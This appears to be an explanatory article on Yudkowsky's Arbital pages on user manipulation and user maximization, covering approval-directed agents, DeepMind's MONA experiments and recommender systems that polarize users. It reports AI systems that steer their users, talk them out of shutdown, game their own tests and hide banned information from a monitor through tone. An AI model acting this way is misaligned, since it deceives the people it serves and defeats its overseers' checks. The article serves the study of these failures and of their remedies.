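# Arbital's pages on user manipulation and user maximization

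## What the two pages argue

*User manipulation* and *User maximization* (2016) are two short pages about the design of artificial intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote them for Arbital, a website for explaining difficult subjects one concept at a time. The pages start from the fact that an AI system working towards a goal usually depends on people, who tell it what to do, answer its questions, and can stop it. If the system picks whatever action is most likely to achieve its goal, it will sometimes choose to influence those people. Yudkowsky calls it user manipulation when an AI influences its users or programmers because that helps it reach its goal. User maximization is the special case in which the user's response is a variable in the formula that the AI maximizes.

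In *Arbital postmortem*, the programmer who built Arbital recalls starting work in January 2015, following Yudkowsky's design and with AI safety as the main topic. The team turned to mathematics around April 2016 and gave up the project in 2017. In February 2025, the staff of the discussion forum LessWrong announced in *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* that they had moved the public pages there. An older mirror survives on GreaterWrong. *User maximization* is dated 31 March 2016. Each of the two pages is a single three-sentence paragraph that states a principle and gives one or two examples.

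Yudkowsky was writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a kind of AI that did not yet exist, with abilities as broad as a person's or broader. His *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (2016), published two weeks before *User maximization*, reported that MIRI and related organizations had become more interested in one cautious version, the Task AGI: a generally capable AI that carries out limited tasks set by its users. The page's running example is an AI that can paint all the cars on Earth pink and then stop. Arbital also calls this design a "genie", after the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and contrasts it with a "Sovereign", which pursues long-term goals on its own. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* gives several reasons why a genie might be safer, including that it can ask its users questions before and during a task. But this contact also creates more points at which the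 task's success depends on a person.

### The default incentive

Yudkowsky packs the argument of *User manipulation* into a single conditional sentence. Spelled out, it has four steps:

1. An AGI has a goal, and it compares plans by how likely they are to reach it.
2. Reaching the goal involves dealing with programmers or users, who may have to give an instruction, grant permission or refrain from stepping in.
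3. Some responses from these people make success likelier than others, and the AGI's own conduct affects which response it gets.
4. Plans that bring about the helpful responses therefore score higher, and the AGI has an instrumental incentive to choose them, meaning a reason to bring something about because it helps to reach a further goal.

Yudkowsky leaves the third step unstated, and most of the objections are to that step. The goal can be about anything, including things unrelated to people, and the argument does not require malice or a wish for power. Similar reasoning appears in a better-known Arbital page on sub-goals, such as gathering resources or avoiding shutdown, that help with almost any goal. *User manipulation* applies this reasoning to the people around the machine.

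The first of the page's two examples is an AGI that wants to improve itself. By default, Yudkowsky writes, it also wants its programmers not to interfere, so a plan that keeps them from objecting is a better plan for self-improvement. The second example is a Task AGI that its makers have "aligned to the point of taking user instructions". It will forecast more success in futures where its instructions are easier, which gives it an incentive to influence what users ask for. This case is more surprising because the incentive comes from partial success at alignment. An AI that ignored instructions would have no reason to care which ones it received.

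In both examples, Yudkowsky describes what happens "by default" or unless someone averts it, that is, if the designers take no special measures. The page does not discuss which measures would work.

The argument uses "manipulation" broadly. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) separates four questions that people tend to conflate: whether a system has an incentive to change people, whether it intends to, whether it does so covertly, and whether the result harms them. Yudkowsky's reasoning concerns only the incentive. An AI could make a user more likely to give an easy instruction by warning them, openly and accurately, that the hard job will probably fail, and many users would be grateful for the warning. It could get the same result with a false warning. The four steps give the AI no reason to prefer one warning over the other. Distinguishing them requires an account of legitimate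 influence, which is hard to give. Steven Byrnes, in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, tries to explain how people distinguish guidance from manipulation and concludes that they do it incoherently, relying on mistaken intuitions about free will.

### Variables and constants

*User maximization* restates the general worry as something a designer can look for in a formula. The objective, X, is the quantity an AI system is built or trained to make as large as possible. A policy, p, is a rule for what the AI does in each situation. Argmax is the operation that picks whichever option gives a formula its highest value. If a designer writes an argmax over X, and X contains an interaction with the user, then in Yudkowsky's words "you've just told the AI to optimize the user".

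The page's example is an AI that chooses the policy p with the highest probability X of carrying out the user's instructions. Everything turns on how the instructions enter X. Suppose they are a variable inside it. The AI then has to add up over the instructions i that the user might give:

X(p) = Σᵢ P(i | p) × P(success | i, p)

The policy appears twice on the right-hand side. A policy can raise X through the second factor, by making the AI better at what the user asks. It can also raise X through the first, by changing what the user asks. If the instruction is instead a constant i₀ that stands outside the formula, the first factor disappears:

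X(p) = P(success | i₀, p)

Now the only way up is to do the job better.

An invented example illustrates the difference. Left alone, a user gives a hard instruction with probability 0.8 and an easy one with probability 0.2. The AI succeeds at the hard task 60% of the time and at the easy one 99% of the time, so X = 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.99 = 0.678. The AI's two other policies are to steer the user so that the easy instruction comes 90% of the time, or to practise the hard task until it succeeds 70% of the time.

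| Policy | X with the instruction as a variable | X with the hard instruction as a constant |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the user alone | 0.678 | 0.60 |
| Steer the user to the easy instruction | 0.951 | 0.60 |
| Improve at the hard task | 0.758 | 0.70 |

If the instruction is treated as a variable, argmax selects steering the user toward the easy task over practicing the hard one. Practice would be the better policy only if it raised the success rate on the hard task above 94%. Even steering the user from requesting the easy task 20% of the time to 41% is better than raising the success rate on the hard task to 70%. If the hard instruction is held constant, steering gains nothing and argmax selects practice.

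Suppose that the users who would have asked for the easy task still do, and that the easy task is no use to those who wanted the hard one. Under steering, the probability that a user gets what they would originally have asked for then falls from 0.678 to 0.258, while X rises to 0.951. This happens because the objective counts fulfilled instructions even when the AI has changed what users ask for.

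The arithmetic would be the same if the response were a person's approval, a click or a rating instead of an instruction, though Yudkowsky mentions none of these alternatives on either page.

### A criterion in terms of causes

In *Open subproblems*, Yudkowsky had already described a related problem in terms of causal paths. Two users want to teach an AI what a strawberry is. The first holds strawberries and other objects up to a webcam, and the second sits in a control room and presses a button whenever the object is a strawberry. "Strawberries" and "events that make the second user press the button" fit the training examples equally well. An AI that has learned the second concept might study the second user and find ways to get the button pressed without any strawberries. Yudkowsky suggests looking at the chain of causes behind the AI's data and forcing the goal to be a relation between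 the object and the button that does not pass through the second user.

Five years later, researchers at DeepMind, Oxford and Toronto worked out a general criterion of this kind. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use causal influence diagrams, in which one node stands for the AI's decision, one or more stand for its objective, and the rest stand for other things in the world. Arrows run from causes to effects. They then ask when the AI has an "instrumental control incentive" on some variable V. Take a policy that is optimal for the AI. Imagine that V, and V alone, took the value it would have had under some decision d, while everything else stayed as it was. If that would change the expected value of the objective, controlling V is a tool for the AI. Keeping X for the objective and writing o for what the AI observes before it decides, the condition is that for every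 optimal policy

E[X with V set as d would set it | o] ≠ E[X | o]

They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision through V to the objective. In the example above, the path runs from the AI's conduct to the user's instruction to the success of the task, and making the instruction a constant breaks that path.

The path can be cut at either arrow. The first is cut if the user has already given the instruction when the AI decides, because the decision can't then change it. A different instruction might still have been more valuable to the AI, but *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) restricts incentives to control to variables that the agent can influence, on the ground that an incentive should predict behaviour. The second arrow runs from the response to the objective. Everitt and colleagues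 cut it for a system that chooses posts to win clicks, by scoring the system on the clicks that a separately trained model predicts. The model has to predict what the original user would have clicked, ignoring changes that earlier posts have made to the user's opinions. Otherwise those changes would still affect the score through the prediction.

The theorem identifies exactly where a path in the diagram makes an incentive possible, but whether the incentive exists, and how strong it is, depends on the numbers. If the AI in the example were equally good at both tasks, the path would still be there, but the AI would gain nothing by steering. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot compare the strength of different incentives and requires knowing the causal relationships in advance, and that the diagrams handle changing relationships badly. The criterion is therefore more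 useful to a designer for ruling manipulation out than for estimating how much of it to expect.

### How far the argument reaches

Yudkowsky's argument depends on the AI being able to foresee and affect the user's response, which is a fair assumption for the advanced planner on Arbital's pages. An ordinary route planner that maximizes the probability of arriving on time would also do better if its users only asked for short trips. No one worries about this, because it doesn't model what users will ask for next and can't influence them before they type a destination.

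The AI itself need not have this foresight, however. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* counts a behaviour as incentivized if it increases the reward the system receives during training. Reinforcement learning makes behaviour that earns a higher score more likely, so a policy that happens to change users in ways that raise the score can become more common even if the system doesn't represent that change. The ability to affect people is harder to do without than foresight.

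An AI with an incentive to manipulate users also may not do so, because it may never find the manipulative policy or the policy's drawbacks may outweigh its benefits. In the worked example, suppose a user who notices the steering shuts the AI off, which counts as a failure. Steering then scores 0.951 multiplied by the chance of going unnoticed. Once the chance of discovery passes about 20%, improving at the hard task scores higher, so watchful users can deter steering. But the chance of discovery is now also a variable inside X, and a policy that lowers it scores higher, so the deterrent works only while the AI is poor at hiding what it does.

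Asking the AI for less than the maximum reduces the pressure to steer the user but doesn't remove it. If the AI accepts any policy with X above 0.65, both leaving the user alone and steering them qualify. Yudkowsky raises a similar doubt about "satisficing", or settling for good enough, in *Open subproblems*, because it puts no upper limit on how hard the AI may optimize. Safety measures can also lead to manipulation. The same page warns that an AI told to keep its impact low might subtly change people's brains so that nobody notices the pink cars.

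The remedy implicit in *User maximization* is to treat the instruction as a constant. This works for the instruction, but users also affect a task in other ways, most plainly by shutting it down. Suppose that in 10 of the 40 failures per hundred at the hard task, the user had called off the job. A policy that talks users out of doing so could raise X from 0.60 to as much as 0.70, the same level that honest practice would achieve. The first example in *User manipulation* describes the same problem, with programmers' interference as the thing to prevent. Treating the instruction as a constant does not solve it.

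An AI can also manipulate the user through clarifying questions. "Paint all the cars pink" leaves open whether toy cars count, and an AI that may ask can word the question so that the user accepts a reading that takes less work. Checks are a third route, and a more troubling one, because Arbital's own designs rely on them. Yudkowsky's *Safe plan identification and verification*, dated a week before *User maximization*, describes a Task AGI that learns the task from examples, instructions and the user's answers to its queries, and then produces a plan. The user asks further questions to confirm that the plan is acceptable. If the AI may proceed only with a plan that passes, passing is part of success. An AI that maximizes success then has a reason to choose its answers for their effect on the user, so the check protects the user only to the extent that something else keeps the answers honest.

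Arbital's contributors knew of this difficulty. Arbital's list of open problems for the Task AGI includes explaining things to programmers without putting them "inside an argmax" for how well the explanation works. Arbital's summary of a page on querying the user includes manipulation among the standard pitfalls.

A genie is supposed to respond to its users, so it can't simply treat every response as a constant. Everitt and colleagues have a separate concept for this, the response incentive, which exists when every optimal policy changes with the value of some variable. They note that designers may want one on a shutdown button so that the AI stops when told to. A designer would like an AI that responds to the user but has no incentive to control the user. These are hard to separate when the AI asks the user a question. The AI asks because the answer will improve its plan, so the answer affects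 success, and the wording of the question affects the answer. This creates a path from the AI's decision, through the user's response, to the AI's objective. Removing that path would mean scoring the AI as if the answer reflected only what the user wanted beforehand, and someone would have to know what that was.

The distinction between variable and constant also gives no answer when the AI acts before the user has given any instruction. A policy must cover those situations too, but there is not yet an i₀ to put into the formula. Arbital's insistence on tasks that end helps a little, because an AI gains from shaping the next request if its objective covers a long series of tasks, but not if it covers only the present one.

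A designer could have the AI predict what the user would say. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who debated Yudkowsky on Arbital, suggested something similar in 2015 for a genie that consults its user. The modified genie would act mostly on predicted answers and consult the user only occasionally. Christiano argued that it would fail catastrophically only if the original genie did or if a prediction was wrong. Yudkowsky (2015) mostly accepted this, provided that the change did not "introduce any new cases of operator maximization", an earlier term for user maximization. But he expected that most genies worth building would be unable to predict their users reliably at the most critical moments.

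## Approval-directed agents as a proposed remedy

An AI that maximizes the approval it will actually receive can gain by deceiving the user or by changing what they approve of. One proposed remedy for this manipulation is to have the AI judge each plan by how the user would rate it now, before the AI has influenced them. Few people would give a good rating to a plan to deceive them, so the AI would drop such a plan even if the deception would have succeeded.

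*Stable Pointers to Value II* (Demski, 2018) reaches this idea through an older problem called wireheading, in which an AI gets a high score by tampering with whatever produces the score. In the "easy problem" of wireheading, an AI acts to maximize the reward it predicts it will get, so it rates hacking the source of the reward as a good plan. The solution is for the AI to judge plans with its current scoring formula, which gives a low score to a plan to rewrite the formula so that it returns a huge number. The "hard problem" is that the formula may depend on how much a human likes the plan, which an AI can usually manipulate. *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (Byrnes, 2026) retells the comparison with matching solutions. Just as the AI should use its current formula to judge a plan to edit the formula, it should use the current human to judge a plan to brainwash the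 human.

Write R(a, H) for the rating that person H gives to action a. Let Hₐ be the person as action a would leave them, and H₀ the person as they are now. The two designs then differ in one symbol:

Maximizing received approval: argmaxₐ E[R(a, Hₐ)]

Approval-directed: argmaxₐ E[R(a, H₀)]

In Yudkowsky's terms, the judge has become a constant. But the AI can't ask H₀ about every action, so it has to estimate what H₀ would say, and most disputes about the design concern this estimate.

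### Hugh and Arthur

Christiano's *Approval directed agents* (2014) describes the design using a human overseer, Hugh, and an AI, Arthur. Arthur estimates how Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh usually doesn't rate anything, because the ratings are hypothetical. One Hugh can therefore oversee many Arthurs, and Arthur can imagine a Hugh with several hours for each decision, assistants and powerful computers.

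Arthur is also supposed to choose one action at a time, without planning to maximize its long-run approval. It gains nothing by using today's action to make Hugh easier to please tomorrow, because tomorrow's rating isn't part of today's score. Hugh can still look ahead, and should give higher ratings to actions he expects to turn out better.

Arthur's behavior depends heavily on how Hugh rates actions. Christiano imagines Arthur deciding whether to drive across a bridge. Arthur thinks the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur crosses, however bad a collapse would be. Hugh should instead give lower ratings to risks that Arthur took without knowing whether they were safe, or rate a collapse as far worse than needless caution.

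The drawback of the design is that Arthur does only what looks good to both of them. In chess, for example, it plays the moves Hugh thinks are good. Christiano suggests having Hugh rate much smaller decisions, such as which line of play to examine next, so that billions of approved steps produce better chess than Hugh could play. Arthur could also help Hugh become a better overseer, or oversee a more capable successor itself.

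Christiano expects an approval-directed agent's errors to be mild. An AI with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the mistake from people who would correct it. If an approval-directed agent's overseer is apathetic and rates actions superficially, the agent merely becomes lackadaisical, and people soon notice. Christiano later grouped this design with AIs that imitate their users or learn their short-term preferences, and called them all "act-based" agents, a name he credits to Yudkowsky. He argued that even a crude model of a person can predict that they would not approve of being killed. An AI with a somewhat wrong model would, in his view, still ask questions and avoid manipulation, which would give its users the chance to correct it.

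That optimism assumes that Arthur isn't looking for Hugh's mistakes. Hugh will rate some actions highly because he doesn't understand them, and an AI that searches hard for high ratings may find those actions. Christiano's answer is to make Arthur approval-directed internally as well. Arthur should perform a calculation because Hugh would approve of performing it, and Hugh would not approve of a search for his errors. Christiano thought the most important open question was probably whether anyone could realistically build an intelligent agent this way, without goal-directed parts inside.

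### Learning approval from examples

Christiano was less comfortable with a version in which Arthur learns what "approval" means from example ratings. Hugh may rate any action at any time, including afterwards, and a clever Arthur will learn that "approval" refers to whatever rating Hugh eventually enters. Christiano claimed that Arthur would still not try to manipulate the ratings. A reader disagreed, arguing that Arthur could correctly predict a high rating for seizing the terminal where ratings are entered and using it to give that action the highest score.

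Christiano replied that an action can affect its rating both by being the thing Hugh rates and by changing Hugh, and that Arthur responds only to the first. Suppose action A raises all of Hugh's ratings by 0.2, but Hugh always rates action B 0.1 higher than A. An AI that maximizes the rating it receives takes A, because doing so earns a rating 0.1 higher than taking B would. Arthur takes B, because Hugh rates B higher whether or not A has changed him.

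This defence fails if the changed Hugh would rank the actions differently. Take these invented ratings:

| Action | Rating from Hugh as he is | Rating from Hugh after the hack |
|---|---|---|
| Leave Hugh alone | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Hack Hugh | 0.1 | 1.0 |

An AI that maximizes the ratings it receives will hack Hugh, because hacking gets a rating of 1.0 and leaving him alone gets 0.9. Arthur has to guess whether a hacked or an unhacked Hugh will enter the ratings, which depends on what Arthur itself will do. If it puts the probability of a hack at q, it expects a rating of 0.9(1 − q) + 0.1q for leaving Hugh alone and 0.1(1 − q) + 1.0q for hacking. Hacking has the higher expected rating once q exceeds about 0.47, so Arthur can end up hacking Hugh because it believes it will. Christiano accepted that this could happen. He proposed keeping each action too small to contain a whole takeover, and defining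 approval as the rating Hugh would give if the action did not take place. Even with these changes, he would not have used this version where the stakes were high.

Demski explains why such a definition is difficult to train into a machine. If people label examples of bridge-building for an AI, the concept "whatever people labelled as bridge-building" fits the examples at least as well as the intended one. More examples can't separate the two, since that would require labelling the same example both positive and negative. The same problem arises with "what Hugh would approve of" and "what ends up in Hugh's ratings". Demski suggests asking people about made-up cases where the two concepts differ, which would require the AI to explain its concepts in terms that people understand.

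### The dispute on Arbital

Yudkowsky's warning about "operator maximization" is part of a longer argument with Christiano in the comments on Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*. Christiano argued that mistakes in predicting people don't look malignant. The failure he worried about was an AI that intelligently pursues alien goals, and he saw no reason why a wrong guess about a person should produce one. In his view, an AI that guesses its user's instructions would not guess one that predictably leads to the user's death, because avoiding that mistake takes no subtle understanding of human values.

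In his answer, Yudkowsky predicted that if Christiano ever wrote down a complete approval-directed design, it would search for proposals the person would approve and find one that would kill them, which they would approve by mistake.

In this scenario the AI correctly predicts that the person will say yes, and the mistake is the person's, so Christiano's point about wrong predictions doesn't cover it. He came closer to the problem when he discussed a classifier that flags instructions the user would strongly object to. He thought it would catch most of them, but granted that something might go wrong if the AI optimized its plans to get past the classifier, which he said should never happen. Whether it happens depends on how widely the AI searches. Suppose one plan in a million would earn an undeserved top rating from Hugh. Arthur will almost certainly not find one among a hundred plans, but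 will find about a hundred among a hundred million. Taking the action with the highest expected rating is a search of this kind, so Yudkowsky's objection holds against the basic procedure. Christiano therefore needs the internal approval-direction to work. Without it, Arthur has no reason to change the real Hugh but may still choose plans that would fool the imagined one.

Yudkowsky also doubted that wrong predictions would be harmless. He imagined ten barrels that only a human can look into. The first nine hold red balls and the tenth white ones. The AI guesses "red" again for the tenth, which is reasonable on its evidence but obviously wrong to the human. He saw cases like this as the reason to keep asking real people. He thought it might be far easier to build a cautious genie that can make a burrito without disturbing much else than one that can predict what people would think of burrito-making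 in the long run. Christiano thought consulting people on every medium-term or long-term decision would soon become impractical.

### A stand-in for the judge

Demski's post raises two difficulties with approval-directed agents, and Byrnes develops both. The first is whether to trust a learned model of the person's judgement. People consider several plans a second, and an AI doing a useful amount of work might need billions or trillions of evaluations, far more than human judges could supply. A learned model has to make these evaluations instead, and its judgements will sometimes differ from the person's. Searching through many plans makes this worse, because the search favours plans that the model overrates.

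The other difficulty is whether such an agent would be capable enough. Demski asks how it could compete with systems that plan ahead, and Byrnes asks how a judge can rate a plan that they don't understand. An AI inventing new nanotechnology might consider exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", a phrase that Byrnes made up. A faithful model of the overseer couldn't evaluate that idea. Christiano later proposed algorithms to strengthen the judge, but Byrnes doesn't expect them to work well.

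Byrnes finds some encouragement in human pride. In his example, Alex admires Hugh, who prizes honesty. Alex wants Hugh's approval and could get it by tricking Hugh into thinking that Alex is honest. But when Alex considers the trick, he imagines Hugh being appalled, so the plan feels bad and he is less likely to carry it out. Alex is judging his plans by Hugh's imagined approval, as an approval-directed design requires. This suggests that such a design is compatible with general intelligence.

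Byrnes notes that other motives can outweigh pride. A commenter added that if the imagined approval drifts away from what is good, nothing corrects it. The analogy also helps less with plans that the judge can't follow. Byrnes says that a string theorist might be guided by the imagined approval of a cartoon character who couldn't evaluate string theory. An AI could perhaps learn honesty from an overseer in this way, but the overseer would be no better able to assess the AI's nanotechnology. Byrnes says, when asked, that he doesn't know whether the analogy leads to a solution.

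### The problem of defining manipulation

If designers could define manipulation exactly, they could forbid it and rely less on a judge. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes considers several candidate definitions of manipulation and rejects them, at least for his purposes.

One proposal is to compare what a person wants after dealing with the AI with what they would have wanted if it had done nothing, and to penalize the AI for any difference. Max Harms, another AI safety researcher, suggested this in 2024 as a stopgap, knowing that it would discourage an AI from discussing the history of philosophy. Byrnes objected that plain facts also change what people want. Harms answered that the penalty applies only to changes in basic values, so the AI could still tell someone that a shop is closed. Byrnes conceded that he might have overstated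 the point.

Another candidate is to compare the person's views with what they would conclude after unlimited reflection. Byrnes thinks this is worth considering but doesn't know how to train an AI to care about something so abstract, or whether such reflection has a definite result. A third option is an AI that supplies information and is indifferent to what people come to want. Byrnes finds this attractive, but he wants AI to explain new and unintuitive ideas, and he doubts that it could do so without caring whether the listener understands. Caring about that means trying to change the listener's beliefs, and their desires may change too.

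His current guess is that no definition is precise enough to build on. That leaves human judgement about which interactions are good, which approval-directed agents rely on. But an AI with a long-term goal could shift that judgement gradually, and its overseers might approve of each step. In an online discussion of Christiano's work, one participant imagined a user who asks an AI for help in staying alive. The AI converts the user to a religion because a church would provide a support group, and the overseer counts the conversion as education. A reader of Byrnes's post was less worried, and expected people's own judgement to distinguish help from manipulation reasonably well. That seems right for blatant cases, such as deceiving someone about what a button does. Using H₀ as the judge offers some protection against slow changes in what people value, but only if H₀ continues to represent the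 person as they were before the changes began. The protection gradually weakens if the AI updates its model of the person after every conversation.

### MONA

Researchers at Google DeepMind have turned part of Christiano's idea into a training method. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, aim to prevent reward hacking, in which an AI earns a high score in a way its designers would not want. They concentrate on hacks that need several steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its own reward and with the rewards that follow later. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, credits the action at step i only with

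rᵢ = rᵢ(immediate) + rᵢ(approval)

where the approval term is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what the action led to.

Unlike Christiano's procedure, MONA trains on ratings that an overseer actually gives, which an AI can influence. Using Everitt and colleagues' criterion for control incentives, Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to control the current state and current rewards but not later ones. It therefore has no incentive to spend weeks making its rater more pliable. They acknowledge that it still has an incentive to mislead the rater about the action under review. For the same reason, MONA can't prevent sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with its user, when a single reply is enough to earn the reward.

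The team tested MONA in three artificial settings, the first two with the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one, the model writes tests for a programming problem and then writes code to pass them. After about 500 training steps, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning was repeating one trivial test ten times. Asked to sort a list, it tested only an already sorted list and wrote code that returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but higher on a separate set of good ones.

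In the second setting, the model summarizes a loan application and then decides on the loan from its summary alone. The team built the data so that nationality always predicts the right decision and cash flow predicts it 70% of the time. A monitor penalizes any mention of nationality in the summary. Ordinary training produced a nearly perfect score with almost no penalties, because the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, in a blog post about the work, put MONA's score at 70%, about the best possible without using nationality. The evidence that the monitor taught the model to hide its reasoning is weaker, because the model still conveyed nationality through tone when the team accidentally reversed the penalty and rewarded mentions of nationality. The team thinks the model already tended not to mention nationality before training.

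The third setting is a small grid in which an agent earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then score with both. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that, in the team's released data, the rate of reward hacking was 91.5% with ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.0% with MONA. The MONA agent behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. MONA also retrained an agent that had started out always hacking.

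None of these settings includes a human to manipulate. The closest is a variant of the loan task in which the team based approval on the decision that a separate, fixed model made after reading the summary. The agent soon learned to slant its summaries so that this model would decide according to nationality, even though the agent still optimized only one step at a time. An overseer who rates actions by their results can therefore restore the incentive to influence whoever produces those results.

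How much capability MONA sacrifices is hard to judge from these tests. The points it lost on loans were ones the designers didn't want, and its code was better. MONA would lose capability where an AI could find a good plan that people don't recognize as good. The team's example is AlphaGo's "Move 37" against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which baffled experts before they saw how good it was. MONA would probably never learn such a move. The team doesn't recommend MONA for current systems and presents it as preparation for much more capable ones.

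The grid experiments used an approval signal computed from an ideal policy, which no real overseer could provide. Heath replaced it with two simple learned classifiers that estimate how likely an action is to be part of intended behaviour or of a hack. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it did what its designers intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with roughly a million in the original work, and mostly ran each configuration once. Heath points out that an agent that fails at most of what it tries has little opportunity to hack. The absence of hacking may therefore show only that the agent had learned very little.

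## Recommender systems and changes in their users

A recommender system is software that chooses which posts, videos or products each user sees. Its owner usually scores it by engagement, meaning clicks, likes or viewing time. These are all user responses, so engagement is the kind of objective Yudkowsky warned about.

A recommender can earn more clicks by better predicting what a user will click now. It can also exploit a weakness the user already has, for instance by offering gossip to someone who always opens it and regrets it. Gorman and Armstrong (2022) warn in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans’ values and irrationalities* that an AI that learns people's values from their behaviour will inevitably also learn about their irrationalities, and can then exploit them. Neither method requires the user to change. User maximization in the full sense happens when the recommender changes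 the user so that later clicks become more frequent or more predictable.

Whether training rewards such changes depends on how far ahead the score looks. Write aₜ for the post shown at step t, uₜ for the user's tastes at that step, and c(a, u) for the chance that a user with tastes u clicks on post a. A short-sighted recommender picks the post with the highest c(aₜ, uₜ). A recommender trained on long-run results maximizes

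X = Σₜ c(aₜ, uₜ), where uₜ₊₁ depends on both uₜ and aₜ

Suppose a left-leaning user clicks on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of right-wing ones. Thirty left-wing posts get 12 clicks on average. Suppose also that seeing ten right-wing posts would irritate this user into clicking on 75% of left-wing posts from then on. Ten right-wing posts followed by twenty left-wing ones would then get 1 + 15 = 16 clicks on average. The short-sighted recommender never does this, because each right-wing post is less likely to be clicked than a left-wing one. The long-run recommender would still get more clicks this way even if it took sixteen right-wing posts to irritate the user.

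### Russell's claim

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave the best-known version of this argument in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He wrote that the way to maximize clicks is to change users' preferences so that they become more predictable, and that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable. He blamed click-maximizing algorithms for the resurgence of fascism, among other consequences. In a later essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell again stated as fact that these algorithms will learn to manipulate people in pursuit of a "long-term objective", but said only that the effect "may be contributing" to polarization and extremism.

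Russell is right about the incentive, provided that the system is trained to maximize more than the next click. It is less clear that the recommenders of 2019 could act on it. Changing someone's tastes is slow and its effects are hard to distinguish from noise, while showing people what they already like gets clicks immediately. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), including Russell, write in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that recommenders have traditionally optimized for the short term, but companies increasingly train them for long-term engagement, typically with reinforcement learning. They acknowledge that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence occurs in practice.

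### Experiments with simulated users

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, considered a recommender that its designers judge by how accurately it predicts clicks. Besides predicting better, it can make its users easier to predict, either by changing their interests or by driving unpredictable users away. Driving users away changes the population the system has to predict without changing any individual's interests.

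They first tested whether training an AI only on its immediate reward keeps it from pursuing such gains. In one test, an agent plays a game against its own previous move. Cooperating loses the agent half a point now and adds a full point to the next round, so an agent trained this way should never cooperate. With ordinary training, agents almost never did. The team then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations the agents often cooperated, even though each learner was still trained only on its immediate reward. Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning, also settled on cooperating 80–90% of the time in three runs out of five, without any selection between learners. A company that repeatedly keeps whichever version of its recommender retains the most users might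 similarly introduce a long-run incentive.

The team also built a toy news service in which users grow more interested in any topic they are shown, and come back more often if they like what they see. Selection among twenty recommenders made them accurate sooner. It also sped up changes in users' interests and in the mix of users, and moved interests further overall. Selection increased the change only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, and reduced it below that level.

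Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied a recommender trained by Q-learning to maximize clicks over thirty political posts. It could choose from a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source, and had to infer each user's politics from their clicks. They simulated five users, including a "strong left" one with the click rates in the example above. In the simulation, seeing posts from the opposing side made partisan users click more on their own side's posts, up to a click rate of 75%. The researchers based this rule on field studies of polarization.

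With left-wing users, the trained recommender used roughly the first quarter of the session to identify their politics. In the second quarter it showed them mostly right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked on. By the second half they had become more partisan, and it showed them left-wing posts. It did the reverse with right-wing users. For the centrist, whom it couldn't polarize, it mostly kept to the user's existing tastes. It used the same strategy with four kinds of user that it had not been trained on.

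Kasirzadeh and Evans define a recommender as exploiting user tampering if it sometimes makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on later preferences. This definition separates changing users from predicting them well. The gain from tampering was small. A crude recommender that chose at random for the first ten posts, then stuck with the source that had earned the most clicks per post, got similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training kept converging on the manipulative policy when a less harmful one would have done about as well. But the crude recommender also benefits from a little accidental polarization, because its random phase shows partisans some opposing posts.

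Carroll and colleagues gave their simulated users tastes that drift towards whatever the users expect to be offered, a rule adapted from an economic model. Users with some tastes choose less randomly, so a recommender can get more engagement by shifting users towards those tastes. A recommender trained with reinforcement learning shifted users strongly towards one such set of tastes. A short-sighted recommender shifted them in the same direction, but less.

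In all three studies, the researchers wrote the rule by which content changes people. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which a reinforcement learning system would act on its incentive to manipulate. The simulations show that a learning algorithm can discover and use such a rule without being told it, but not whether real people follow the rule, or how strongly. The rules also conflict, so a tactic that works in one simulation could backfire in another. In the news service, showing people a topic makes them like it more, while in the political simulation, showing partisans the other side's posts drives them further towards their own.

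### Two remedies and their costs

One remedy is to penalize a recommender for moving users away from how their preferences would have developed anyway. Carroll and colleagues approximate that natural course by simulating what users would come to like if a recommender showed them random items. They then score each item the user chooses three times: by the user's actual tastes uₜ, by their initial tastes u₀, and by their tastes after a random feed, uₜʳ. With r for the engagement value of an item, the objective becomes

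X = Σₜ E[r(aₜ, uₜ) + ν₁ r(aₜ, u₀) + ν₂ r(aₜ, uₜʳ)]

where ν₁ and ν₂ set the weight of the added terms. With equal weights, and with full access to the simulated users, the results were:

| Recommender | Score by actual tastes | Score by initial tastes | Score by tastes after a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

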